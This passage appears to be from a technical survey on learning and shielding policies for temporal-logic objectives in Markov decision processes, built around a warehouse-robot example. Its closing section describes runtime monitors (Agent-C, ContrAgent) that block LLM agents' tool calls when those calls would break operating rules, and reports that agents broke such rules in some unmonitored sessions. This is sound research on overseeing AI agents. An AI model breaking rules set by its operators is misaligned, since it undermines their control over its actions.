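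For the robot with its random sink, the smallest probability in the model is 0.01. The best suboptimal policy takes the shortcut once, before the declaration, and falls short of the optimum by 0.01. $2^{-k}$ first drops below 0.01 at stage 7, and with probability at least 98 per cent every policy from then on is optimal. If the crash probability is one in a million, the same happens from stage 20, though that stage needs millions of samples. The learner cannot detect that it has reached such a stage. A designer who stops it after stage 10 has a guarantee only if the crash probability cannot be below one in a thousand.

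Regret bounds are weaker. A learner's regret is the total amount by which its policies have so far fallen short of the optimal one, and an algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. Majumdar and others published such an algorithm for linear temporal logic in 2025. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that this guarantee allows a learner to use non-optimal policies infinitely often. A learner that used the shortcut policy in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would have a regret of only 20 after a million episodes, but it would never stop using a policy that ends in the pit.

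The methods that converge in the limit estimate a model, so they may have to store a number for every combination of state, action and next state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) avoids this with an undiscounted version of Q-learning. The learner fixes the value of a target state at 1 and that of a failure state at 0. In all other states, it makes the usual update with $\gamma=1$ and $r=0$.

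In ordinary Q-learning, the discount factor makes errors shrink with each update. Here the expected time until the run ends does this instead. The estimates converge to the true values with probability one, and the designer doesn't need to know or set any parameter that depends on the transition probabilities. On a standard set of benchmarks, a variant that replays each episode backwards needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

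The proof requires that every run ends, so end components may contain only target or failure states. The warehouse violates this condition because the robot can stay at the dock forever. The dock's value must then equal the larger of itself and the value of leaving, and any number at least as large as the value of leaving satisfies that equation. Chang and Bansal note that merging each maximal end component into one state removes the problem. But the designer must know the support to merge them correctly, either from the simulator's code or from enough samples and a trustworthy $p_{\min}$.

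## Errors in the learned policy and in the model

A trained policy may occasionally choose an action it should never choose, and a model built from samples may have wrong probabilities or omit a rare outcome. Whether the robot still meets its four requirements with probability one depends much more on the kind of error than on its size.

### The set of actions decides

In a finite product MDP, a memoryless policy produces a finite Markov chain. With probability one, a run of this chain enters a bottom component and visits all of its states infinitely often. The policy therefore meets a Streett objective with probability one exactly when every reachable bottom component satisfies all the Streett pairs. The bottom components and their reachability depend only on which transitions have positive probability. So if two policies have the same support in every state, either both meet the objective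 with probability one or neither does.

The randomised policy described earlier, which chooses uniformly among the actions of a good end component, therefore keeps its guarantee if training changes these probabilities, as long as all stay positive and no other action is added. If the robot should choose "to dock" on half of its visits to the junction but learns to choose it on one in a hundred, it still meets all four requirements, but more slowly.

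The same fact limits what training can achieve with neural networks. A network usually computes action probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are positive, so every available action gets some probability, and all such networks have the same support. Unless rounding turns a tiny probability into zero, a fully trained network meets an objective with probability one only if an untrained one does too. In the warehouse, the robot keeps taking the shortcut now and then under either network, so it eventually falls into the pit with probability one. Training delays the fall, perhaps by years, but only removing actions can prevent it. The designer can mask the dangerous actions at run time, or have the robot always take the most probable action, which works if that action is the right one in every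 product state the robot can reach.

### One wrong action in a thousand

Suppose the robot follows the one-bit policy, which alternates between dock and shelf, but chooses one particular wrong action with probability 0.001 whenever it has the chance. The consequences depend on the action:

| Wrong action | never P | D infinitely often | S infinitely often | M only finitely often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
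| shortcut at A | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| reset at A | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| stay at D | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| idle at S | holds | holds | holds | holds |

With "shortcut", the chance of a crash is $0.001\times0.01=10^{-5}$ per visit to the junction. The robot survives a million visits with probability $(1-10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, about 0.00005, and an endless run with probability zero. With "reset", the robot still serves the dock and the shelf but goes to the override station about once in a thousand visits to the junction. These detours never stop, so the fourth requirement fails with probability one, although few operators would notice. An occasional "stay" or "idle" adds about a thousandth of a step to each round trip.

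An extra action breaks a safety requirement if it can lead to a bad state, and a co-Büchi requirement if it makes a bad state recur. It breaks a Büchi requirement only if it can lead to a state from which the policy may never return to the target. Losing an action can't break a safety requirement that the policy already meets, but it can break a Büchi or co-Büchi requirement. For example, if rounding removes "to dock", the robot never returns to the dock.

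### Errors that become rarer

Many training schedules reduce random exploration over time. Suppose the robot takes a wrong action on its $k$-th visit to the junction with probability $e_k$, independently of earlier visits. If the sum of all $e_k$ is finite, the robot almost surely makes only finitely many mistakes, by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the sum is infinite, it almost surely makes infinitely many, by the second lemma. The fourth requirement therefore still holds almost surely despite mistaken resets when $e_k=0.001/k^2$, but not when $e_k=0.001/k$.

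"Never P" is stricter. In their proof about safety and PAC learning, Alur and colleagues write the probability of staying safe as an infinite product $x_0x_1x_2\cdots$, where $x_i$ is the probability of choosing the safe action after $i$ safe steps. If every factor is positive, the product is positive exactly when the sum of the $1-x_i$ is finite, but it equals one only if every factor is one. Mistaken shortcuts with $e_k=0.001/k^2$ lead to the pit with a total probability of about 0.000016, which still violates the requirement.

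With $e_k=0.001/k$, the robot falls into the pit with probability one, but the chance of a fall reaches one half only after about $10^{30{,}000}$ visits to the junction. This policy fails by the strict definition as completely as one that always takes the shortcut.

The standard convergence proofs for Q-learning require the agent to try every action infinitely often. A robot that explores this way keeps choosing "reset", so its learning run violates the fourth requirement no matter how good its estimates become.

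### How close to one is close enough

A learning algorithm may guarantee a policy that succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For a deterministic memoryless policy on a product with $n$ states and smallest positive transition probability $p_{\min}$, this implies success with probability one if $\varepsilon < p_{\min}^{\,n-1}$. If such a policy succeeds with probability below one, a run can reach a bottom component that violates a pair. The shortest path there has at most $n-1$ steps, so, as in the earlier argument for safety, the policy fails with probability at least $p_{\min}^{\,n-1}$. For a randomised policy, $p_{\min}$ must be the smallest positive transition probability after multiplying in the action probabilities.

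With one bit of memory the robot has ten product states, and $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, so the argument requires $\varepsilon<10^{-18}$. In the warehouse a much larger $\varepsilon$ is enough, because a deterministic policy that takes the shortcut even once fails with probability at least 0.01. But some models come close to the bound. For example, a robot might start at the top of an icy staircase with nine steps above a pit. If on each step it slips down one level with probability 0.01 and otherwise gets off safely for good, it lands in the pit with probability $10^{-18}$.

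Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about $10^{-16}$ apart, so a program that uses them to compute the robot's chance of success on the staircase will return exactly 1. Two hundred steps would reduce the failure probability to $10^{-400}$, smaller than any positive double-precision number.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) give a better test in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*. They prove that if a deterministic memoryless policy meets a parity objective with probability at least some $m>0$ from every state, it does so with probability one from every state. In an ordinary MDP, this holds because the policy would succeed with probability zero from any state in a bottom component that violated the objective.

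The tester therefore only needs to look for a reachable state from which success is impossible, and doesn't have to decide whether success from the dock has probability 1 or 0.999999. On the staircase, the probability of success is very close to 1 at the top and exactly 0 in the pit. A crude estimate can distinguish a probability of one half from zero, but the tester also has to know that the pit is reachable, which again depends on which transitions have nonzero probability.

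### When a network confuses two states

A policy network takes the product state as input and may give nearly the same output for two states that need different actions. Suppose a network that should follow the one-bit policy ignores the bit. If it always takes its most probable action at the junction, it fails, as any fixed choice there does. If it chooses randomly between "to dock" and "long way", ignoring the bit does no harm, because either action is acceptable in both states.

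Randomizing actions doesn't help if the two states have no acceptable action in common. Suppose the robot must visit the override station exactly once, to complete a start-up procedure, and the product records whether it has done so. At the junction, "reset" is necessary before the visit and forbidden after it. If the network confuses these two states, the robot keeps returning to the station when "reset" has any positive probability, and never completes the procedure when the probability is zero.

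If the designer knows which states the network confuses, finding a policy that works despite this is a problem of partial observation. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) classifies such problems by type of objective, for models whose transition probabilities are also uncertain. When the transition probabilities are known and only the agent's view is limited, deciding whether the agent can succeed with probability one is EXPTIME-complete for safety, reachability and Büchi objectives, but undecidable for co-Büchi objectives. The requirement that the robot eventually stop using the override station is a co-Büchi objective, so no algorithm can decide every problem of this type.

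Checking a particular network is much easier. If the network has no memory of its own and the product is small enough to list, the designer can run the network on every product state, note which actions have positive probability, and inspect the bottom components.

### Wrong numbers and missing outcomes

Errors in the model follow a similar pattern. If a model has the right support but the wrong probabilities, the end-component analysis gives the right answer, and a finite-memory policy that succeeds with probability one in the model does so in reality too. For thresholds below one, the numbers matter. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, bounds their effect. If two models have the same support and $n$ states, and their transition probabilities differ by at most $\delta$, the best achievable probabilities of meeting a parity objective differ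 by at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{\delta}{p_{\min}}\Big)^{2n}-1 .$$

For the warehouse's five places, with $p_{\min}=0.01$, an error of $\delta=0.00001$ changes the best probability by at most 0.01, and an error of 0.0001 changes it by at most 0.105. With $\delta=0.001$, the bound exceeds one, so it doesn't limit the change in probability. When $\delta$ is small, the bound is roughly $2n\delta/p_{\min}$. Chatterjee shows with an example that any bound must grow at least in proportion to $n\delta$.

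Experiments confirm that estimated probabilities can mislead a designer who works with thresholds. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) built safety mechanisms for three simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action. Mechanisms that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Those that allowed for sampling error met it, but earned less reward until they had more data. With 15 test episodes per evaluation and three random seeds, these runs can't establish a safety level precisely, but a proof guarantees safety for the mechanisms that allow for sampling error.

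A single missing transition can cause a larger error than any inaccuracy in the transition probabilities. Chatterjee's example compares two models with the same two states. In one model, each state leads only to itself. The other differs only in that the first state leads to the second with probability $\varepsilon > 0$. Starting from the first state, the probability of visiting the second infinitely often is 0 without this transition and 1 with it, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

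If the model of the warehouse lacks the transition from the shortcut to the pit, the shortcut appears to reach the shelf every time, while the long way sometimes fails. A planner that prefers fast routes will therefore choose the shortcut on every trip. The randomised policy that uses all the component's actions will also take the shortcut repeatedly. A one-bit policy built from "go", "long way", "back" and "to dock" is unaffected, because it depends only on the outcomes of these four actions. Choosing a policy with few actions and testing those thoroughly is therefore safer when parts of the model are doubtful.

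Transitions that exist only in the model are also harmful. If a designer wrongly assumes that a locked door occasionally opens, the analysis will show that, in the model, a robot that keeps trying gets through with probability one. In reality the robot waits at the door forever, breaking no safety requirement but never reaching its target. Models written by hand can easily contain such transitions, but samples introduce them only if a sensor misreports the outcome.

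Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume the support is known, since engineers typically know which variables may change in a given state and only have to estimate how likely each change is. This is convincing for software but less so for robots, whose parts may break in ways the engineers did not anticipate.

### Planning against the worst allowed model

A robust MDP replaces each outcome distribution with a set of distributions, for example all those within some distance of an estimate. At every step an imaginary opponent sees the agent's action and picks a distribution from the set. The agent's policy must work against every such opponent.

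The 2025 paper by Asadi and colleagues gives algorithms that decide whether the agent can satisfy the objective with probability one. The algorithm for reaching a target set deletes states and actions in rounds, as for an ordinary MDP. However, it keeps a state only if the agent can force a positive chance of reaching the target whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can't force a positive chance of reaching a deleted state.

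Given a state and a set of states, the algorithm needs to check only whether some action gives the set positive probability under every allowed distribution, and whether every action gives it positive probability under some allowed distribution. In the warehouse, the long way is useful only if every allowed distribution gives the shelf positive probability. If even one allowed distribution gives the override station positive probability, as with the faulty gate earlier, a robot that relies on the long way isn't guaranteed to stop visiting the station.

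For parity objectives, Asadi and colleagues apply the same idea recursively, one priority at a time. They tested the resulting algorithm on slippery grids of up to 50 by 50 cells, where the agent must alternate forever between a resource in the leftmost column and one in the rightmost, much like the robot with its dock and shelf. Their program solved each of the 135 instances within a minute. A variant with a better worst-case bound solved only 120. These experiments measure speed and don't show how often a robust policy exists.

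This approach needs more than sampled data because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, a confidence interval can't prove that an unseen transition is absent. If the allowed sets include every unseen outcome, the opponent can send the robot to the pit from anywhere, and no policy meets "never P" with probability one. So the designer again needs to know the support or a minimum transition probability.

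The opponent may also change the probabilities over time, and then even knowing the support isn't enough. Suppose wear makes the long way less reliable with each attempt, so that the $k$-th attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$. Every attempt can succeed, yet with probability 0.29 none ever does, since $(1-\tfrac12)(1-\tfrac14)(1-\tfrac18)\cdots\approx0.29$. Asadi and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the sets of distributions to be closed. A closed set either contains a distribution with success probability zero, in which case the algorithm doesn't rely on the action, or has a positive lower bound on the success probability. A guarantee of recurrence for a real machine therefore also assumes that maintenance keeps the machine's success rates from approaching zero.

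When the agent cannot guarantee the objective with probability one, *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the best probability that the agent can guarantee. The paper considers sets of distributions defined by linear inequalities. For a given deterministic, memoryless policy, only the opponent has choices left, and the calculation takes polynomial time. It first finds the regions where the opponent can keep the run forever and make the largest recurring priority odd, then computes the opponent's highest probability of steering the run into one of those regions.

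The second part is a linear program. Its variables are the expected number $x_s$ of visits to each state $s$ and the expected number $f_{s,s'}$ of moves from $s$ to $s'$. Dividing $f_{s,s'}$ by $x_s$ gives the transition probability that the opponent uses. The constraints that keep these probabilities in the allowed set become linear when multiplied by $x_s$. A designer can use this calculation to find the worst-case success rate of a trained policy. Asadi and colleagues build a method around it that finds the best policy by repeated improvement.

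The baseline translates the problem into an ordinary stochastic game in which the opponent chooses among the corners of each set. When actions had many possible outcomes, the new method was often ten to a hundred times faster on the largest problems that both could solve, and it solved inventory problems with about 1,200 states within two minutes. On grids where each action had at most three outcomes, the baseline was roughly ten times faster and could solve problems with more than 10,000 states.

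If the corners are listed explicitly, the robust problem can be translated into a stochastic game in polynomial time, and then solved in polynomial time with the algorithm Kalai reported in November 2026. This argument doesn't work for sets that have a short description but exponentially many corners.

### Several candidate models

Assuming that an opponent can change the model at every step is often too pessimistic. Suppose the shelf has two entrances and one is permanently locked, but the robot doesn't know which. If it picks an entrance by coin toss at each attempt, it will get in with probability one. In a robust MDP, the opponent could lock whichever entrance the robot has just chosen, and the robot would never get in.

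*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* introduced a model for this situation. The model is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them is the true MDP throughout the run, and a single policy must work whichever one it is.

*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two card games to illustrate what such a policy can learn. In the first, someone has removed one card from a deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, and must eventually name the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, names it correctly with probability one. In the second game, someone has added a duplicate of one card. The player can count how often each card appears and name the most frequent one, but after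 any number of draws that card may not be the duplicate, so the probability of success can come as close to one as desired without reaching it.

The difference is whether a single observation can rule out a candidate. Seeing a card proves that it isn't missing, but no finite series of draws proves that a card isn't the duplicate. Similarly, one successful passage through an entrance proves that it isn't locked. If two candidate models differ only in how often the long way fails, the robot can't tell them apart with certainty, but it doesn't need to do so to meet its four requirements.

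A policy can therefore keep a list of the candidates that its observations have not yet ruled out. The list can only get shorter. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) calls this property monotonic information gain and proves that if any policy succeeds with probability one, so does a policy with finite memory, whose size is exponential only in the number of candidates. This makes the problem much easier than general partial observation. The next table compares the difficulty of deciding whether a parity objective can be attained with probability one.

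| What the agent doesn't know | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| the exact probabilities, if it knows the support | polynomial time |
| the distribution, which an opponent picks from a set at each step | quasi-polynomially many questions about the sets |
| which of a list of models is true | PSPACE-complete, but polynomial time for a fixed number of models |
| the current state | undecidable |

Chatterjee and colleagues show that the third row also applies if the agent only has to get arbitrarily close to probability one, as in the game with the duplicate card.

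A list of candidate models suits a designer who has a few specific faults in mind, such as a locked entrance or a broken sensor. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true model isn't on the list, so a fault that nobody thought of is as damaging as a transition missing from a single model.

### Promises for a finite mission

Many of these failures take so long to appear that the robot will have been scrapped first. For a mission of limited length, a designer can state a probability of violation that covers small errors as well. If the risk of violating a safety requirement is at most $r$ at each step, whatever has happened before, the risk over $T$ steps is at most

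$$1-(1-r)^T\le rT .$$

Under the one-bit policy, the robot visits the junction about 2.1 times per round trip. If it mistakenly takes the shortcut with probability 0.001 per visit, it therefore has a 0.021 probability of falling into the pit during a mission of 1,000 round trips. To reduce that probability to 0.001, the probability of a mistake must be below about 0.00005 per visit.

Liveness requirements need a substitute, because no finite mission can violate them. A limit on waiting can replace "infinitely often", and a limit on the number of visits can replace "only finitely often". In the last row of this table, the robot mistakenly chooses "reset" with probability 0.001 each time it visits the junction.

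| Endless requirement | Promise for 1,000 round trips | Probability of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| never P | no fall into the pit | 2.1% |
| D and S infinitely often | at most six attempts at the long way on any trip | 0.1% |
| M only finitely often | at most eight visits to the override station | 0.03% |

If the robot can make both kinds of mistake, the chance that it violates at least one of these requirements is at most the sum of the two probabilities, about 2.2 per cent. The designer therefore has to divide the acceptable risk among the requirements.

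Errors in the model add to the risk. Suppose that, for every action, the model's probability for any set of outcomes is within $\eta$ of the true probability (a total variation distance of at most $\eta$). Then the model's probability for any event in the first $T$ steps is within $T\eta$ of the true one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' analysis of how much reward their method loses includes a term of this form.

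For undiscounted rewards over whole runs, they replace $T$ with a bound on the expected time until a run violates the requirement or settles in a safe region. Their conservative formula for this bound gives $10^{21}$ steps for a model with five places, two automaton states and a smallest transition probability of 0.01.

Even for a finite mission, $T\eta$ is of limited practical use. A thousand round trips take about 4,100 steps, so keeping this term below 0.001 requires $\eta$ below about $2.4\times10^{-7}$. Estimating all the transition probabilities that precisely would take trillions of trials per action.

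Counting accidents directly takes far fewer trials. If an action has caused no accident in $N$ independent trials, its accident probability is below about $3/N$ with 95 per cent confidence, because a larger probability would have produced at least one accident at least 95 per cent of the time. If the mission uses the action $m$ times, the risk is then at most about $3m/N$. To keep the risk over a thousand uses to 0.001, the robot needs about three million trials without an accident. That is still a lot, but the designer doesn't have to know a minimum transition probability.

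The guarantee covers only one mission. If every mission carries a risk of 0.001, a violation becomes more likely than not after about 700 missions. But the operator can improve the policy between missions. If the first mission carries a risk of 0.001 and each later one carries at most half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 0.002 however many missions follow.

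## Enforcing the objectives at run time

A designer who knows which transitions are possible can correct a learned policy while the robot is running, without retraining it. The usual tool is a shield, a program that checks the actions a policy proposes and blocks or changes some of them. The shield doesn't need access to the policy's inner workings, so it can correct even a neural network that nobody understands.

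### Removing unsafe actions

To build a shield for a safety requirement, an algorithm first deletes the bad states. Then, as in the Streett algorithm, it deletes every action that might lead to a deleted state and every state left without actions. The shield allows exactly the actions that remain. In the warehouse, the algorithm deletes the pit and then the shortcut. If the policy is randomised, the shield sets the probabilities of blocked actions to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one.

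*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two guarantees of such shields. An agent that starts in one of the remaining states never reaches a bad state, whatever actions its policy selects. The shield also never changes the choices of a policy that already avoids the bad states on its own.

The shield repairs the safety failure of a softmax policy, which always has some chance of taking the shortcut. With the shield, the probability of a fall is zero on a mission of any length. The shield also repairs two other requirements. The actions it allows connect the dock, junction, shelf and override station, and a memoryless softmax policy uses all of them, so it visits the dock and the shelf infinitely often with probability one. For the same reason, it keeps visiting the override station, so the fourth requirement still fails.

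A shield can also protect the robot during training. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned better. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions at every step. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, agents whose shields allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001 earned high rewards early and had few accidents. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it had accidents throughout training.

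### Why liveness is harder

A safety shield can wait to intervene until the policy's next action might make a violation unavoidable. With a liveness objective, no single step requires the shield to intervene. For example, a robot that idles at the shelf can always idle for one more step and still return to the dock later. But if the shield never intervenes, the robot may idle forever.

A fixed list of allowed actions doesn't help either. Blocking "idle" would force the robot to leave the shelf, but it would also forbid harmless pauses. A shield that allows up to a hundred pauses in a row would still block a policy that pauses a hundred and one times before leaving, even though that policy meets the requirement. Every fixed limit blocks some policies that meet the requirement, so no shield of this kind is as permissive as a safety shield.

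### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, handle liveness with a shield that gradually changes the probabilities of actions. The name stands for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. A strategy template (a strategy is another name for a policy) describes a large set of successful policies through three kinds of restriction:

- The agent must never use an unsafe action.
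- It may use a co-live action only finitely often.
- If it infinitely often visits states where the actions of a live group are available, it must use actions from that group infinitely often.

The robot's requirements lead to the following template:

| Requirement | Restrictions |
|---|---|
| never P | "shortcut" is unsafe |
| D infinitely often | "to dock" and "back" each form a live group |
| S infinitely often | "long way" and "go" each form a live group |
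| M only finitely often | "reset" is co-live |

A policy that follows this template keeps leaving the dock and the shelf, so it keeps returning to the junction. There it keeps using both "to dock" and "long way", and the long way succeeds infinitely often with probability one. It eventually stops using "reset". All four requirements therefore hold with probability one. Infinitely many policies follow the template, including one that alternates between "to dock" and "long way" on successive visits to the junction.

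An algorithm can compute templates from the graph alone. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) presents one that, for a Büchi objective, works backwards from the target. The first live group contains the actions that lead to the target, the next those that lead to the states of the first group, and so on. Actions that leave the winning region are unsafe. For a parity objective, the algorithm handles the priorities one at a time, from the largest down, and takes no longer in the worst case than a standard algorithm for parity games. It treats chance as an opponent, but a later algorithm computes templates for almost-sure satisfaction.

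### Counters that change the probabilities

The shield counts how often the agent has used each co-live action $a$, and calls this number $n_a$. For each live group $H$, it counts the visits to the group's states since the agent last used one of its actions, and calls this number $n_H$. If the policy proposes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$, the shield gives it the weight

$$w(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

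Here $\gamma>0$ is the enforcement strength, not a discount factor. The shield replaces negative weights with zero and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again. The threshold must be small enough that at least one action always remains.

Suppose that at the junction the trained robot chooses "to dock" with probability 0.02, "long way" with 0.70, "shortcut" with 0.08 and "reset" with 0.20. The designer sets $\gamma=0.1$ and $\theta=0.05$. The next table shows six successive visits to the junction, with the counters in the order "to dock", "long way", "reset". Both early attempts at the long way succeed.

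| Visit | Counters | to dock | long way | reset | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 77.8% | 22.2% | reset |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 11.8% | 78.4% | 9.8% | long way |
| 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 21.6% | 68.6% | 9.8% | long way |
| 4 | 3, 0, 1 | 28.6% | 62.5% | 8.9% | reset |
| 5 | 4, 1, 2 | 34.4% | 65.6% | 0% | to dock |
| 6 | 0, 2, 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | long way |

The second reset reduces the weight of "reset" to zero, so the robot can never use it again. On the first visit, "to dock" falls below the threshold and becomes unavailable, but its counter soon makes it available again. Once the resets are used up, the robot returns to the dock after an average of 4.5 visits to the junction. If the shield blocked only "shortcut" and "reset", the average would be 36 visits.

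### What the shield guarantees

Anand and colleagues prove that, for every $\gamma>0$, the shielded policy obeys the template on every run. If the template guarantees the objective almost surely, so does the shielded policy, provided the agent starts in the winning region.

A co-live action's weight reaches zero after at most about $1/\gamma$ uses. If the agent keeps neglecting a live group, the group's counter grows until all other actions fall below the threshold, and the agent then has to choose from the group. In the example, this happens after at most 133 consecutive visits to the junction without a return to the dock. Without a threshold, the robot would still return with probability one, but there would be no fixed limit on the number of visits before it did.

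The operator can change $\gamma$ while the robot is running, for example to send it to a charger urgently when the battery is low. The proof still holds as long as $\gamma$ stays above some fixed positive number. If $\gamma$ shrank towards zero too quickly, the growing counters might never outweigh the policy's preferences.

The shield may also lower the reward that the policy was trained to earn. For any $\varepsilon>0$, small enough values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ give the following guarantees:

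| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| no history of a given length loses more than $\varepsilon$ of its probability | the history can still lead to a run that meets the objective |
| the average change in the action probabilities stays below $\varepsilon$ | the template contains only live groups |
| the discounted reward falls by less than $\varepsilon$ | the objective is attainable from every state |
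| the long-run average reward falls by less than $\varepsilon$ | the objective is also a Büchi objective, and every state can reach every other |

The last guarantee extends to a parity objective if the agent can reach a state of larger even priority from every state of odd priority.

How small $\gamma$ must be depends on the policy. The proof of the second guarantee bounds the average change by

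$$\tfrac12|A|^2\theta+\frac{|A|\,\gamma}{(1-m)^2},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $m<1$ is the highest probability with which the original policy neglects a live group. With four actions and a policy that chooses the live action only twice in a hundred visits, $m$ is 0.98 and the second term is $10{,}000\,\gamma$. To keep it below 0.01, the designer needs a $\gamma$ below one in a million. This is a cautious bound, but it shows that a shield must act very gently if it is to leave a badly matched policy almost unchanged.

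Rules about safety and persistence can reduce the reward much more. If the robot earns 1 for each arrival at the override station, a policy that keeps choosing "reset" earns an average of 0.5 per step. Every policy that meets the fourth requirement earns an average of zero, so no shield can preserve this average reward. The robot can keep almost all of its discounted reward, because a small $\gamma$ lets it use the station many times before it has to stop. If some states are losing, Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy inside the winning region with a safety shield and adding the liveness rules afterwards.

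### Several objectives, and conflicts between them

The 2023 algorithm combines several parity objectives by computing a template for each, merging the templates' restrictions and keeping only the states that are winning for every objective. The designer can add an objective later by computing one more template, much as they can add one more policy in decoupled planning.

The merged restrictions conflict when all of a state's actions are unsafe or co-live, or when a live group has no usable action left in one of its states. The algorithm then gives such states an odd priority larger than all others in every objective, which requires the agent to visit them only finitely often, and recomputes the templates.

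This sometimes rules out a solution that exists. Suppose a robot must keep charging its battery at either of two chargers but eventually stop using the first. From a junction, the robot can go to the first charger or to a lobby. From the lobby, it can go to the second charger or back to the junction. Both chargers lead back to the junction.

The template for charging has one live group, which contains the actions from the junction to the first charger and from the lobby to the second. The other template makes the first of these actions co-live. The junction then has no usable action in the live group, so the algorithm requires the robot to visit the junction only finitely often. Every round trip passes through the junction, so the algorithm finds no solution. Yet the robot could go from the junction through the lobby to the second charger and back, forever.

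Such failures seem to be rare in practice. In 1,400 benchmark games against an opponent, the 2023 program found every winning state. When it received all objectives at once, it was faster than an existing solver in more than 90 per cent of the games, and its speed advantage was larger when objectives arrived one at a time.

Templates also help when an action becomes unavailable. For a lasting fault, the shield marks the action as unsafe and checks for conflicts. For a temporary one, it leaves the action out until it works again.

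### The FactoryBot experiments

Anand and colleagues tested their shield on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. In each grid, a robot earned rewards in one region and had to keep visiting a target region elsewhere. The distance between the regions was 70 to 90 per cent of the side length in 189 grids and 10 to 20 per cent in the other 194. They first trained a policy to maximise average reward without regard to the target, then ran it with the shield for 100,000 steps from a random starting point.

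The experiment compared the shield with a simple method that makes the policy's choices more random. When every state can be reached from every other, a policy that gives all actions a positive probability already visits the target infinitely often with probability one. The experiment therefore measured how often the robot visited the target and how much reward it gave up.

When shielding and extra randomness reduced the reward by the same amount, the shielded robot visited the target much more often on average. Extra randomness made the robot wander over the whole grid, so it rarely visited the target even when it lost a lot of reward. Raising $\gamma$ increased the number of visits and lowered the reward, and both effects were stronger when the regions were far apart. Anand and colleagues plotted these results as curves. They didn't compare their shield with earlier ones, whose programs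 were unavailable. They also used the shield to guide a simulated lunar lander onto its landing pad, but published only recordings of this test.

### Missing transitions, hidden states and tolerated risk

Templates don't depend on the transition probabilities, but the designer must know which transitions are possible. If the model lacks the transition from the shortcut to the pit, the shield will allow the shortcut.

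The shield also needs the current state as input. If the robot can't observe its state, a safety shield must track every state the robot might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. In some models this blocks every useful action. Counters are harder to adapt, because the shield can't determine with certainty whether the robot has just visited a state in a live group.

Liveness may also depend on other people, such as someone clearing a blocked aisle. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields from specifications that state such assumptions explicitly. When the environment breaks an assumption, the method repairs the specification at run time and weakens the goals only if necessary. The guarantee then applies to the repaired goals, which may be weaker than the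 designer's original ones.

Even safety shields lose their strong guarantees if the designer tolerates some risk. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the risk within a given threshold and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. Suppose a fair coin sends the robot into one of two rooms, each with an action that certainly destroys it, and the tolerated risk is 0.5. A policy that uses the destructive action in only one room meets the threshold, so a shield that leaves all such policies unchanged must allow the action in each room. It then also allows a policy that uses the action in both rooms, which always destroys the robot. The shield can't distinguish these policies because it has information only about the room the robot has entered.

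Many existing probabilistic shields block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a certain factor, and Heck and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee any overall level of safety. Several of the new shields they propose keep the risk below the threshold, but in models like the two-room model, any shield that does so must block some acceptable policies. Requiring probability one avoids this problem because the shield can check each action separately.

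### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Researchers have also begun to enforce temporal rules on agents built from large language models, which act by calling tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks before each tool call whether some continuation of the session could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the model has to propose something else. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 70 per cent of sessions without Agent-C and in all of them with it. The share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 42 to 43.5 per cent.

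The broadest evidence comes from Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, who tested their system ContrAgent on four benchmarks. It translates each rule into a finite automaton that reads the agent's tool calls, and blocks any call that would break a rule permanently. One benchmark, SOPBench, has agents follow the operating procedures of seven customer services, including a bank and a library. Xiao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per service and averaged three trials:

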